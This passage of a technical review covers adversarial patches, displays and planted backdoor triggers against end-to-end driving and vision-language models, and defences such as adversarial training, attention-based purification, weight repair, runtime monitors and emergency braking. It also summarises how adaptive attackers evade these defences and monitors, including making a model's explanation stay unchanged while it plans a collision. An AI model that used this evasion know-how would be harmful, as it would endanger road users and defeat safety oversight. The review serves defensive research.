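A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced the attack's successes against TCP from 13 to 9 of 14 single-intersection routes. In four of the five failures, the victim covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away, so the filter offered little practical protection. These figures don't quite match the main table, which lists 13 such routes and no failures for TCP.

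The evidence that the diversion would go unnoticed is weaker, partly because no human passengers took part. The victim ran no red lights but broke the rules at two of five stop signs, where it stopped behind another vehicle and did not stop again after that vehicle left. The other comparisons use driving statistics such as hard braking. Normal driving averaged 97 hard brakes per run, which is implausibly many separate events for such short routes, so the study probably counted moments in the simulation.

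The main results also lack a control with a blank display or an ordinary advertisement on the leading vehicle. A network trained on traffic may tend to follow the vehicle ahead, and a vehicle close in front hides part of the road. After the pattern changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time with SimLingo and 78% with TCP, compared with about 50% by chance if left and right were equally likely. The patterns clearly seem to have an effect, but the leading vehicle itself may account for part of the success.

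### The model-car test

Sun and colleagues also had TCP drive a small model car behind another that had a phone screen on its back. They tested it indoors in two settings with different floors and lighting. The TCP car was instructed to go straight, and its average steering angle without a pattern was close to zero. In the first setting, it steered an average of 20.5 degrees left during the phase meant to send it left, and 13.1 degrees right during the opposite phase. In the second setting, it steered an average of 10.0 degrees right.

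This shows that a pattern on a real screen, filmed by a real camera, can change the steering of a real vehicle. It doesn't show that the vehicle would abandon its route, because the test had no junction or destination. In the set-up described, camera images go to a server, which sends back steering commands. The description doesn't mention satellite positions, which are rarely usable indoors. The test therefore can't show whether the attack works against the rule that protected TCP in the Carnegie Mellon study.

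### Why the two studies disagree about TCP

The two studies' results most likely differ because of the agent's configuration. Wong and colleagues used TCP's submitted code, with the satellite rule on. Sun and colleagues report using default settings and PID controllers to convert the waypoints into steering, but they don't say whether the rule was on. If it was off, the results are consistent, because a patch also moved TCP out of its lane in the Carnegie Mellon tests once the rule was removed.

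The network's weights probably aren't the reason. JackZebra's main tests used a version of TCP trained for a newer benchmark, but the transfer test included a model from TCP's original developers, and the victim followed all four of the attacker's routes to the end. The simulator version was different, and the software around the network may have been too.

The kind of pattern could also matter. A patch on the road is in view for a few seconds before the car passes it, while a display on a leading vehicle can stay in view for the whole drive and change its picture. This helps the attacker if the network's output reaches the steering. It is less clear how it would help against an active rule, since even a constant false angle, injected directly, did not get TCP out of its lane. But that experiment did not test an angle that changes during the drive, so it doesn't rule out an effect from a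 changing display.

The road layout also affects what an attack has to do. On a straight road or in a bend, the car has only one correct way to go, so the steering patches had to push it out of its lane. At an intersection, the wrong exit also has a proper lane, so the attacked car can take it and still drive normally. A system might resist one of these failures better than the other.

Intersections should also be where the satellite rule helps most, because the target points continue along the original route and the diversion leads away from them. Whether the rule takes effect there depends on how far away the next point is, and Wong and colleagues don't say how many of their protected locations are intersections. Sun and colleagues observe that the victim keeps steering back towards its planned route. Either the rule or the network's learned tendency to steer towards target points could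 explain this.

The two papers don't settle the question. It would help to know whether the rule was on during JackZebra's 39 runs with TCP and, if so, how often it replaced the network's angle. Without that information, we can't treat the 34 successes as evidence that a visual pattern can defeat the rule, or the Carnegie Mellon results as evidence that TCP is safe from diversion at intersections.

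### What the simulations leave out

A satellite rule may work less well on real streets than in CARLA. In Jaeger and colleagues' CARLA set-up, the simulated satellite position is off by about 0.7 m on average, and filtering reduces this to less than 0.1 m. In a real city, tall buildings can cause errors of several metres. A sideways error of 0.1 m changes the direction to a target point 10 m ahead by about 0.6 degrees, and an error of 3 m changes it by about 17 degrees. With errors that large, a rule strict enough to reject a patch's false angle would often reject a correct plan too.

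The map has to be right as well. CARLA's target points lie exactly in the centre of the lane, and the lanes in those driving tests had no static obstacles. On a road with a closed lane, the camera-based plan might correctly go round the barrier while the satellite rule steered the car towards it. The agents in those tests also drove at less than 35 km/h, so the results don't cover faster driving.

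Wong and colleagues switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches because bright daylight had bleached their colours. This made the test easier than it would be with real patches, since shadows and glare did not change how the patches looked. JackZebra's display, by contrast, failed in some runs in rain and in low sun.

The agents are research programs, and Wong and colleagues know of no real vehicle that uses any of the three they tested. A commercial car may have other runtime checks, such as a comparison with lidar. It may also have an operator who can see that it has left the booked route, which would help more against a diversion than against a sudden swerve.

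## Hardening the model: adversarial training and removal of planted triggers

The satellite rule that kept TCP in its lane did not change the network's weights. Engineers can also try to repair the network, but patches and planted triggers need different repairs. Adversarial training does not teach a model to ignore a backdoor trigger that never appears in the disturbed images, and removing a backdoor does not protect the model against patches.

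### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average error on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average error after each image has become as misleading as a set limit allows:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of error( *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y* ) ]

where *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for an image, *y* for the correct output, *δ* for the disturbance and *ε* for the limit on its size. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the software approximates the worst disturbance in a few steps before each update of the weights, which makes training much slower.

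*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first attempt to apply adversarial training to end-to-end driving models. The team argues that disturbing the images alone doesn't suit a planner built of several modules. Each module has its own measure of error, and a disturbance that ruins the map may barely affect the planned path. The later modules also receive information about the image only through the earlier ones. A disturbed image may never produce the tracking errors that would harm the motion forecast most, so the forecasting module isn't trained to handle them.

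### Noise between the modules

The MA²T method adds noise to the image and to the features passed between modules. It adds noise in five places in UniAD, which has modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, predicting occupied space, and planning, and in four places in VAD, whose modules are less distinct.

All the noise is designed to maximise the sum of the modules' errors. This worked better than aiming each noise at the nearest module's own error or aiming all of it at the planning error, even though planning error was the measure of success. Of all the single omissions the team tried, leaving out the noise between tracking and motion forecasting did the most harm.

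MA²T also adjusts how much each module counts in the total. Every 100 batches of images, it calculates

ratio = module's latest error / module's previous error

and gives more weight to modules with an above-average ratio, whose errors are falling more slowly than the others.

The evidence for this balancing step is weak. The reported weights hardly differed, ending between 0.981 and 1.023, although the published formula should push them much further apart. The team also reports that planning error rose from 1.23 to 1.31 m without the step. But the main results list the full method's error as 1.72 m under what seems to be the same attack, which is inconsistent with the 1.23 m figure.

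### Why hardened VAD looks worse than no defence

The main test was open-loop on nuScenes and measured the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds. The attacks were white-box perturbations. "Ordinary" is the average of four standard versions of adversarial training. All figures are in metres.

| Attack | UniAD, no defence | UniAD, ordinary | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, no defence | VAD, ordinary | VAD, MA²T |
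|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| FGSM (one step) | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| PGD (several steps) | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack (a combination) | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

On UniAD, MA²T clearly helped against the strong attacks, but it did worse against FGSM than ordinary adversarial training did, although the paper describes it as consistently better.

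On VAD, ordinary adversarial training did worse than no defence in 23 of 24 combinations of training version and attack. The training made VAD less sensitive to attack, with AutoAttack adding only 0.19 m of error, compared with 0.62 m without a defence. But it also raised VAD's error without an attack by about half a metre, to 1.24 m, so the total error under attack was still higher. Measuring only the error added by an attack would make this training look successful.

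MA²T has a similar problem on VAD. It reduced the error under attack by 2 to 11 cm but increased the error without an attack by 35 cm. It would lower the average error only if the car were under attack more than three quarters of the time. For UniAD under AutoAttack, the threshold is about a fifth of the time. Average error is a crude measure of safety, since one large mistake can matter more than many small ones, but real attacks are surely far rarer than either threshold.

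Oddly, the hardened VAD's error was lower under PGD (0.89 m) than with no attack (1.08 m), and it fell as low as 0.72 m with perturbations that the team computed on other models. Training on perturbed images may have left the model less suited to clean ones, or the clean figure may be wrong, in which case MA²T could reduce accuracy on clean images by less than reported.

None of these tests included a patch, and a model that has practised only on faint changes may not cope with one.

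### The closed-loop test

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also ran both planners in the CARLA simulator and added one fixed perturbation to every camera image. These are the driving scores, in which higher is better:

| Planner | No defence, no attack | No defence, attack | MA²T, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |

The attack barely affected UniAD, so there was little damage for MA²T to prevent. A final score of 35.39 would be a strong recovery for VAD, but the paper's text gives the score as 26.87, which would mean almost no recovery. For hardened UniAD, the success rates for emergency braking and for traffic signs are both exactly 27.41%, and one may be a copying error. The paper gives no closed-loop scores for the hardened planners without an attack, so whether hardening worsens normal driving is unknown here too.

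### After 2024

Direct successors to MA²T seem to be rare, probably in part because of the computing cost. UniAD needed three passes through the data, each taking a full day on eight data-centre GPUs. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call adversarial training impractical for large vision-language models because it is expensive and harms normal performance.

Their alternative inspects the image before the driving model uses it. A separate network reconstructs the image, making larger errors on patterns unlike those it was trained on. If the errors are concentrated in one region, the software treats that region as a patch and paints it grey. If they are spread across the frame, it treats them as a perturbation and adds corrective words to the driving model's prompt. The gains were modest, averaging 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against perturbations. *AD²* also proposes a detector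 for attacks on end-to-end driving agents instead of retraining.

Training on ordinary image damage takes less computation than adversarial training, but it gives limited protection against attacks. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) trained a driving model on images with faults such as blur. The model scored an average of 90.78 out of 100 across five kinds of damage and 91.27 on clean images, so the training did not make normal driving much worse. But blur doesn't push the plan in any particular direction, whereas an attacker looks for the most harmful change. *Off the Rails* suggests that GTRS-Aug's training on altered images partly protected it from patches, but DERAIL's perturbations still worked very well on it.

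### Hard scenes made for one planner

In October 2026, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz applied the worst-case idea to traffic in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They first examined why two planners crashed in the NeuroNCAP simulator. In about 96% of the collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle but failed to avoid it.

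The team then searched for vehicle movements that would make each planner crash. To avoid rendering a new video from the cameras at every step, they ran the search on a copy of the planner's planning head, connected to a small network that supplied the positions of vehicles and lanes directly. The search adjusted another vehicle's steering and acceleration until that vehicle threatened the path the copy would choose. The team separately calculated a safe escape for each scene and discarded scenes that had none. They rendered only the final 50 scenes per planner as realistic video, with the escape as the correct answer. The search and rendering took about 100 GPU-hours per planner, compared with an estimated 4,300 if the search had used the real planner.

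These are the collision rates after training on 50 scenes of each kind:

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovering from the car's own drift | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted dangerous vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Dangerous vehicles aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scenes made for the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Scenes made for this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

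The last two rows show that weaknesses differ between planners. The difference was clearest for DiffusionDrive, which kept only about a third of the improvement when it trained on SparseDrive's scenes. Part of the advantage over scripted scenes comes from better answers rather than harder traffic, since DiffusionDrive's rate fell to 30.8% when it trained on scripted scenes with the new method's escapes as the answers. Normal driving changed little, with average path error rising by at most 6 cm.

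The work covers only traffic behaviour. Every scene has a single threatening vehicle, with no misleading patterns and no pedestrians or cyclists. The training also leaves the perception layers frozen, so a patch distorts the image features exactly as before. In *GWMDriveVLA*, training on additional kinds of image damage did not improve robustness while the image features stayed frozen, which is another reason not to expect protection against patches. A planner that responds more strongly to detected vehicles might also respond more strongly to phantom ones, though the study did not test this.

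### Screening the training data

The most direct defence against a backdoor is to find the poisoned examples before training. A developer can look for answers that don't fit the images, or for examples with unusual internal features. Messaoud and colleagues do one version of this for driving data by sampling groups of similar paths.

Screening training data works only if it catches nearly every poisoned image. Twenty poisoned images were enough to plant the traffic-cone backdoor in lane detectors, so if an attacker had inserted 100, a screen that caught 80% would still have left enough. Screening also can't help a carmaker that buys a finished model without its training data. Three defences from 2026 work on the finished model instead. Two have results on general models that describe photographs or answer questions about them, and the third has results on robot arms, but none has results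 on a driving model.

### CleanSight: when the trigger takes attention from the question

A vision-language model divides the image into pieces and gives each piece a weight, called attention, every time it produces a word. The words of the prompt receive attention too. In backdoored models, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that the trigger draws attention away from the prompt. Their defence, CleanSight, measures

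*S* = attention on the image / attention on the prompt

in several middle layers and compares the result with 200 clean examples. If the ratios are abnormal, it makes the model ignore the image pieces with the most attention. The weights don't change.

Across six attacks and four datasets, the attack success rate fell from 92–100% to less than 5%. Blurring the image left the rate above 84% in every case. Randomly deleting 90% of the image pieces hardly helped, so the benefit comes from removing the right pieces.

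The cost to normal answers was usually small but not always. In one case, the score on clean questions fell from 66.5% to 53.3%.

In a car, false alarms could be a more serious problem. The usual threshold flags about 1% of clean images by design. At two images a second, that would average one false alarm every 50 seconds, and each would hide the parts of the scene that the model was attending to most, which could include a pedestrian. A correct alarm can also hide a person who is holding the trigger, as in the red-balloon attack. All six attacks in the study used digital patterns rather than real objects.

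### Removing a hijacked direction

CleanSight leaves the backdoor in the model and has to suppress it every time. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, remove it from the weights once, before anyone uses the model. The directions in the title belong to the change in weights during fine-tuning:

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(original)

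Each Δ*W* is a large table of numbers, and a standard decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of the change. The team compared these directions in backdoored and clean models. Most differed by less than 30 degrees, but in each of the six attacks one direction differed by more than 70 degrees. The backdoor had apparently replaced a direction that normal fine-tuning would have used for the task.

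A defender normally has no clean model for comparison, but a rough one is enough. The team's method, OrthoPurify, fine-tunes the original model for eight steps on 64 clean examples and marks any direction more than 50 degrees away from the result. It then subtracts the marked part of the change:

*W*(repaired) = *W*(fine-tuned) − Δ*W* · *D* · *D*ᵀ

where the columns of *D* are the marked directions. If fine-tuning moved the weights 3 units along a normal direction and 2 along a marked one, the repair keeps the 3 and deletes the 2.

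OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Performance on clean inputs mostly held up, though one score fell from 70.2% to 61.4%. Further fine-tuning on clean data often left the backdoor working. In the team's comparison, OrthoPurify stopped every attack of a type called TrojVLM, which keeps most of the normal answer and so disturbs the model less, while CleanSight let through 11.7% of them.

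The method needs the original weights and assumes they are clean. A carmaker could obtain those weights if its supplier had fine-tuned a public model and disclosed which one, but not if the supplier had trained the whole model itself, as in the threat model behind the red-balloon attack.

### TMT: watching a robot for planted behaviour

A planted response in a robot or car may consist entirely of normal-looking movements, so *TMT* (2026) monitors the internal features of a vision-language-action model while it runs. One network learns what the features entering the model look like in normal runs. Another learns to predict how the features change from one layer to the next. TMT raises an alarm if either network detects a large enough deviation.

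The main tests used a simulated robot arm with three existing backdoors. The detector was trained on normal runs of three tasks and tested on seven other tasks.

| Planted response | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs with a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing the task (BadVLA) | 100% | 0.57% | 0 decisions |
| Pursuing a different goal (GoBA) | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 decisions |
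| Opening the gripper (DropVLA) | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 decisions |

On a real robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. The test covered only two new tasks with 30 runs each, and a simpler detector did equally well.

The layer check needs an earlier run, in which the detector caught the backdoor on a familiar task, to identify which layer to monitor. On the new tasks, the check on incoming features alone caught only 15.2% of DropVLA runs. A car that first encountered a trigger in an unfamiliar situation might therefore have much less protection than the 73.6% figure suggests.

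The delays and false alarms would also matter more on the road. If a car made two decisions a second, a delay of 5.68 decisions would last nearly three seconds, and at 15 m/s the car would travel about 43 m in that time. A false-alarm rate of 8.57% per task would give an 83% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tasks.

The study also tested a way to remove the backdoors. A copy of the model is given the scene without the trigger, and the backdoored model is trained to take the same actions when the trigger is present. The success rate on the original tasks with the trigger in view rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%. The method works only after the defender has found the trigger, because the training needs matching scenes with and without it.

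### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can design around it. Someone making a patch can wait until the car is on sale and compute the patch against the hardened model, but someone planting a backdoor has to finish before the buyer inspects the model, so the buyer can adjust the defence afterwards.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attacked their own hardened planners by adding noise between the modules. When the attack targeted planning error, MA²T reduced UniAD's error by 3.49 m, or 58%. That implies a drop from about 6.0 to 2.5 m, still twice the hardened planner's normal error. A roadside attacker can't insert noise between modules, so 2.5 m is not an estimate of the error such an attacker could cause. The study did not run the more realistic test of computing a new patch against the hardened planner.

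The adaptive attacker against CleanSight trained the backdoor to keep the attention ratios normal or to spread attention evenly over the image. The defence still held the attack's success rate to 0% in seven of nine tests and to at most 7.4% in the other two. Some of these evasive backdoors also worked less well without any defence. The researchers argue that a trigger can't work without drawing the model's attention. That is plausible for a small patch the model would otherwise ignore, but less clear for a cyclist or an overtaking car, which a driving model should attend to anyway.

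Yang, Zhou and colleagues let the attacker penalise any weight change outside the normal directions. With a mild penalty, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time until OrthoPurify removed it, but a slightly stronger penalty cut this to at most 5.5% even without a defence. These tests used a threshold of 20 degrees instead of the default 50, so the default may not be safe against such an attacker. Lowering the threshold is realistic, though, because the buyer can choose it after receiving the model.

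The three attacks in TMT's main tests were not designed to evade it. An attacker with full control of training could try to keep the model's internal features normal while the trigger is in view, and the reported detection rates don't measure how well TMT would detect such an attack.

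## Checks outside the model: plausibility tests, other sensors and emergency braking

Adversarial training and backdoor removal can make a planner more reliable, but it may still choose a bad path. Engineers can also add checks that limit the consequences when it does. The satellite rule in TCP is one example. Such a check doesn't depend on identifying the cause of a bad plan, so it can work against a patch, a planted trigger or an ordinary error. How well it works depends largely on where its information comes from.

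### Rejecting the unsafe winner

In the toy example of candidate scoring, a small image change left "drift left" with a score of 2.08 and "keep lane" with 2.07. In such planners, according to *Off the Rails*, the scoring step is the only barrier between perception and the motion command. A safety filter adds another:

chosen trajectory = the highest-scoring *τᵢ* with clearance(*τᵢ*) > 0

*DriveReferee* (2026) describes a way to calculate the clearance without any learned parts. Software simulates how the car would follow the trajectory, starting from its current speed. At each simulated position, it measures the distance from each of the car's four corners and its centre to the nearest place where the car must not be, such as another vehicle or the ground beyond the road edge. If a point is already in such a place, its clearance is zero.

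Suppose "drift left" points 2 degrees off course at 15 m/s, and a barrier runs along the left edge of the 3.5 m lane. After four seconds, the car's centre would be 2.1 m left of the middle of the lane, and its left side would be about 3.05 m left of the middle. The barrier is only 1.75 m from the middle, so the path crosses it and the clearance is zero. The filter therefore picks "keep lane" despite its lower score, and would still do so if an attacker raised the score of "drift left" to 20.

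The filter needs data on the car's speed and shape, the edges of the road, and the current and predicted positions of other vehicles. If an empty oncoming lane lay to the left instead of the barrier, a filter that had data only on where the tarmac ends would accept the drift.

The filter also fails if it relies on the camera affected by the patch. If the patch also makes the system place the barrier 1.5 m too far left, at 3.25 m, "drift left" passes with 0.2 m to spare. If the system detects a vehicle that isn't there, the filter rejects the safe path. *DriveReferee* takes its map from the system's own representation of the scene. It uses the check to sort candidates during training, but a filter in a car that took its map from the same source would inherit the camera's errors.

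The filter in *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition* (2025) favours paths with more clearance, rules out those that turn faster than the vehicle can, and allows a limited number of retries, so sometimes no candidate path passes. In an older design, the Simplex architecture, a simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance takes over when the main one threatens safety, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. The simpler controller also needs correct information about the road.

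A filter can also repair a plan instead of rejecting it. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) corrects the trajectory at every step while a diffusion planner generates it. On benchmark scenes chosen because they ended in collisions, the collision rate fell from 100% to 10.29%. This is good evidence that filters can fix ordinary planning errors, but it doesn't show what happens when the perceived positions of other vehicles are wrong.

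### What a second source can contradict

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves. A flat poster that looks like a vehicle to a camera should produce no vehicle-shaped echo in either, and a painted "kerb" has no height. A false lane line is harder to expose this way because real lane lines are flat too. A detailed map can't show whether a vehicle is ahead, but it can help with false lane lines because it shows where the lane should run. Like the satellite rule, this check needs a correct map and an accurate position.

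Some wrong plans don't contradict any of these sources. If a written sign causes a model to take a legal turn onto the wrong road, the path is clear and stays in a lane, and only a comparison with the booked route would reveal the problem.

When two sources disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. If the car brakes whenever either the camera or the radar reports an obstacle, a patch that hides a vehicle from the camera does little harm, but a phantom vehicle reported by the camera still stops the car. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, the phantom has no effect, but hiding a real vehicle from the camera is enough to cause a crash. A third sensor and a majority vote would handle both cases if the pattern affects only one of the three sensors.

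Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee an independent check. The stereo-camera attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues also worked on a system that combined stereo with lidar. Once software merges the two sources into a single estimate, there may be no separate measurement to check it against.

### Emergency braking on deceived and independent data

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, measured how much an independent source matters. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in closed loop in the MetaDrive simulator. The car drove at 50 mph towards a slower vehicle in six situations, including a sudden stop and another car cutting in.

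The team altered the network's outputs directly, by amounts taken from earlier attack studies, instead of showing patches to the camera. It falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead, the desired curvature of the path, or both. The results therefore show what happens after a patch has worked, but not how often a patch would work.

Without any protection, every run with false outputs ended in an accident. (The system also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs with correct outputs, mostly when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly.) These are the shares of accidents that each protection prevented:

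| Protection | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, reacting after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and firmware checks | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Automatic braking on deceived data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Automatic braking on independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, firmware checks and braking on deceived data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, firmware checks and braking on independent data | 100% | 53% | 52% |
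| Learned backup controller | 33% | 40% | 23% |

Automatic emergency braking depends on the time to collision:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

A car driving at 50 mph behind a vehicle doing 30 mph closes the gap at 8.9 m/s, and the simulated system starts to brake when the time to collision falls below 5.9 seconds. At a true distance of 20 m, the time is 2.2 seconds and the car brakes hard. If a false output adds 38 m to the distance, the calculated time is 6.5 seconds and the car doesn't brake. With an independent sensor, the system calculates the right time even when the camera's distance is wrong, so the prevention rate rises from 19% to 100%.

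Chen and colleagues note that some real cars have separate sensors for emergency braking, others may use the same network's predictions, and some switch emergency braking off while driver assistance is active.

Independent data made almost no difference when the curvature was false. Braking prevented about 40% of the resulting accidents because the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and stopped before it left the lane. Every test included a vehicle ahead, and on an empty road nothing would have triggered the brakes.

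The learned backup controller shows that a protection can cause accidents of its own. The team gave it correct sensor data, and it took over when its commands differed from openpilot's for long enough. When openpilot received false distances, the backup cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but the car then left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of runs.

### When protections get in each other's way

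When both outputs were false, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver together with the firmware checks and automatic braking prevented 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the braking system, which had the highest priority and overrode the driver.

The table doesn't fit this explanation very well. The rate fell to 38% when the team added only the firmware checks, and rose again when the team also added automatic braking. The checks, which block acceleration and braking commands outside a set range, may have caused most of the conflict. It isn't clear how, since they changed the driver's results much less in the other two columns. A run with the driver and automatic braking but no firmware checks would help show whether the checks were the main cause.

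A driver who reacted faster helped most against false curvature. The driver alone prevented 77.5% of those accidents with a reaction time of 1 second, 48% with 2.5 seconds and 40% with 3.5 seconds. When the driver, the firmware checks and emergency braking that relied on deceived data were all active, ice that reduced road friction by 75% lowered the prevention rate from 47% to 18%.

The simulated driver followed fixed rules and always responded to a warning. For example, it steered back when warned that the car was too close to a lane line. The team falsified the curvature but not the lane lines, so this warning kept working. A real patch might distort both. In the Toyota Camry trials with false lane data, the lane departure warning never sounded.

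### Trusting uncertain predictions less

A system can also limit the damage by detecting when its own predictions are unreliable. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tried this on openpilot against the patch from *Dirty Road Can Attack*. The work is now mainly of historical interest because the version of openpilot it modified still steered by detected lane lines.

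They had noticed that openpilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the patch. When it fell below a threshold, their system estimated how uncertain each point on the lines was:

total variance = data variance + model variance

The first part covers noise in the image and comes from the network's own estimate. The second covers gaps in what the network has learned. The system measured this second part by running the network 20 times with different parts of the network randomly switched off and calculating how much the outputs varied.

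The system then moved each lane line inwards by its uncertainty and worked out a cautious path between them. It blended this with openpilot's usual path, using the confidence *c* as the weight:

path = (1 − *c*) · cautious path + *c* · usual path

If the usual path bends 1 m to the left, the cautious path bends 0.1 m to the left, and *c* is 0.2, the car aims 0.28 m to the left. The system also reused the most confident prediction from the last 0.35 seconds and braked while confidence stayed low.

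In the LGSVL driving simulator, the patches moved a car running the original openpilot 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways. With the modified version, the car moved 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch, and stayed in its lane. On recorded highway images, the reduction was about 67%.

The patches were computed to bend the path without having to keep the confidence high. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to do both, but Jiao and colleagues did not test this. They also don't report how often the system would brake for worn markings or glare, although it drove normally in their tests without an attack.

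Later work applies the idea to end-to-end planners. *UncAD* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of the map that the car builds as it drives, and uses that estimate together with collision risk to choose among candidate trajectories. In *SUPER-AD*, Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call current end-to-end systems "uncertainty-blind" and build a camera-based map of drivable areas that includes the system's uncertainty about each one. They designed it for ambiguous or poorly visible scenes. A deliberate pattern may be harder to catch this way, because it can make a network produce a wrong output with high confidence.

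### When the explanation changes

Some vision-language-action models output a short explanation along with the trajectory, such as "slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking". In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a change in the explanation reveals a change in the path. They gave NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 images from 1,996 scenarios, first clean and then with eight disturbances: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, darkening and brightening.

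The explanation changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. The average path deviation was 21.8 m when it changed and 4.1 m when it didn't. These figures are easy to misread because the deviation combines all 64 waypoints:

deviation = √( Σ (distance between the two paths at waypoint *t*)² )

If every waypoint moves by 1 m, the measured deviation is √64 = 8 m. So 21.8 m corresponds to about 2.7 m per waypoint, and 4.1 m to about 0.5 m. The ratio between them is still large. But the study counts a deviation above 5 m as unsafe and describes it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, although 5 m corresponds to only about 0.6 m per waypoint.

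Used as an alarm, a changed explanation detected 64.7% of such deviations and gave a false alarm in 10.2% of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, the false-alarm rate was 27.1%. The method as tested can't run in a car because it needs a clean version of the same image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but have not tested this.

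In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) check whether the path carries out the manoeuvre stated in the model's explanation, which doesn't require a clean image. They collected 150 explanations and paths from the newer Alpamayo 1.5 and found a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there. In 26 of the 100 remaining cases, the path didn't match the explanation. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

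Their monitor uses another AI model to judge whether the planned path matches its explanation. Adding map data made the model more accurate, because on a bend the raw path can look like a lane change. The best version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Without map data, the same model flagged five unsafe paths and 28 safe ones. The monitor can't catch an unsafe path that matches its explanation. It also depends on a reliable explanation, which the team had selected by hand.

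None of these tests involved an attacker. Newer studies do, and their results are discouraging. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that deliberate image changes can make Alpamayo plan a collision while its explanation stays the same word for word. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) found that a check that compares a robot arm's stated plan with its actions caught simple attacks almost perfectly, but did no better than chance once the attacker adapted to it.

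The mismatch between words and path also occurs without an attack. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) shows a case in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated action was to yield, but its planned path steered without slowing down. A monitor could catch this by comparing the words with the path, but would miss it if it only looked for changes in the words.

### The cost of a false alarm

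A planner that makes ten plans a second makes 36,000 an hour. To reject no more than one safe plan in 1,000 hours of driving, a check could wrongly reject at most one safe plan in 36 million. The best monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* wrongly rejected one in five, about seven million times that rate. Its test scenes were chosen for variety, so the rate on ordinary roads may be lower.

The harm depends on what the car does next. If it brakes to a stop and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, the driver behind needs a gap of at least

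gap = speed × reaction time

A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds travels 22.5 m at 15 m/s, or 45 m at 30 m/s, before starting to brake. A driver following one second behind has a gap of only 15 m or 30 m at those speeds. An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose, using a pattern that reliably sets off the check to make the car stop.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only after two flagged plans in a row. When Yu and colleagues tried this with a small open model as the judge, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%. At ten plans a second, waiting for the second plan adds only a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m.

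Computing speed is a bigger obstacle. One of the language models used as a judge took 3.75 seconds per plan, during which a car at 30 m/s travels about 112 m. A model that returns probabilities instead of text took about a tenth of a second but flagged 38 of the 91 safe plans.

A car can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. With a stricter threshold, 77% to 88% of the map-based monitor's alarms were correct, but the monitor detected only 27% to 42% of mismatches. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for disruptive responses such as a fallback manoeuvre, and a looser one for recording the plan for later review. A car could ease off the accelerator first and brake hard only if an independent sensor confirmed the danger.

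### UN Regulation 155 and the missing test

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity rules for type approval, the official clearance a vehicle model needs before sale in countries that apply the regulation. The version in force from January 2025 does not name any test that uses patches, planted triggers or other visual patterns.

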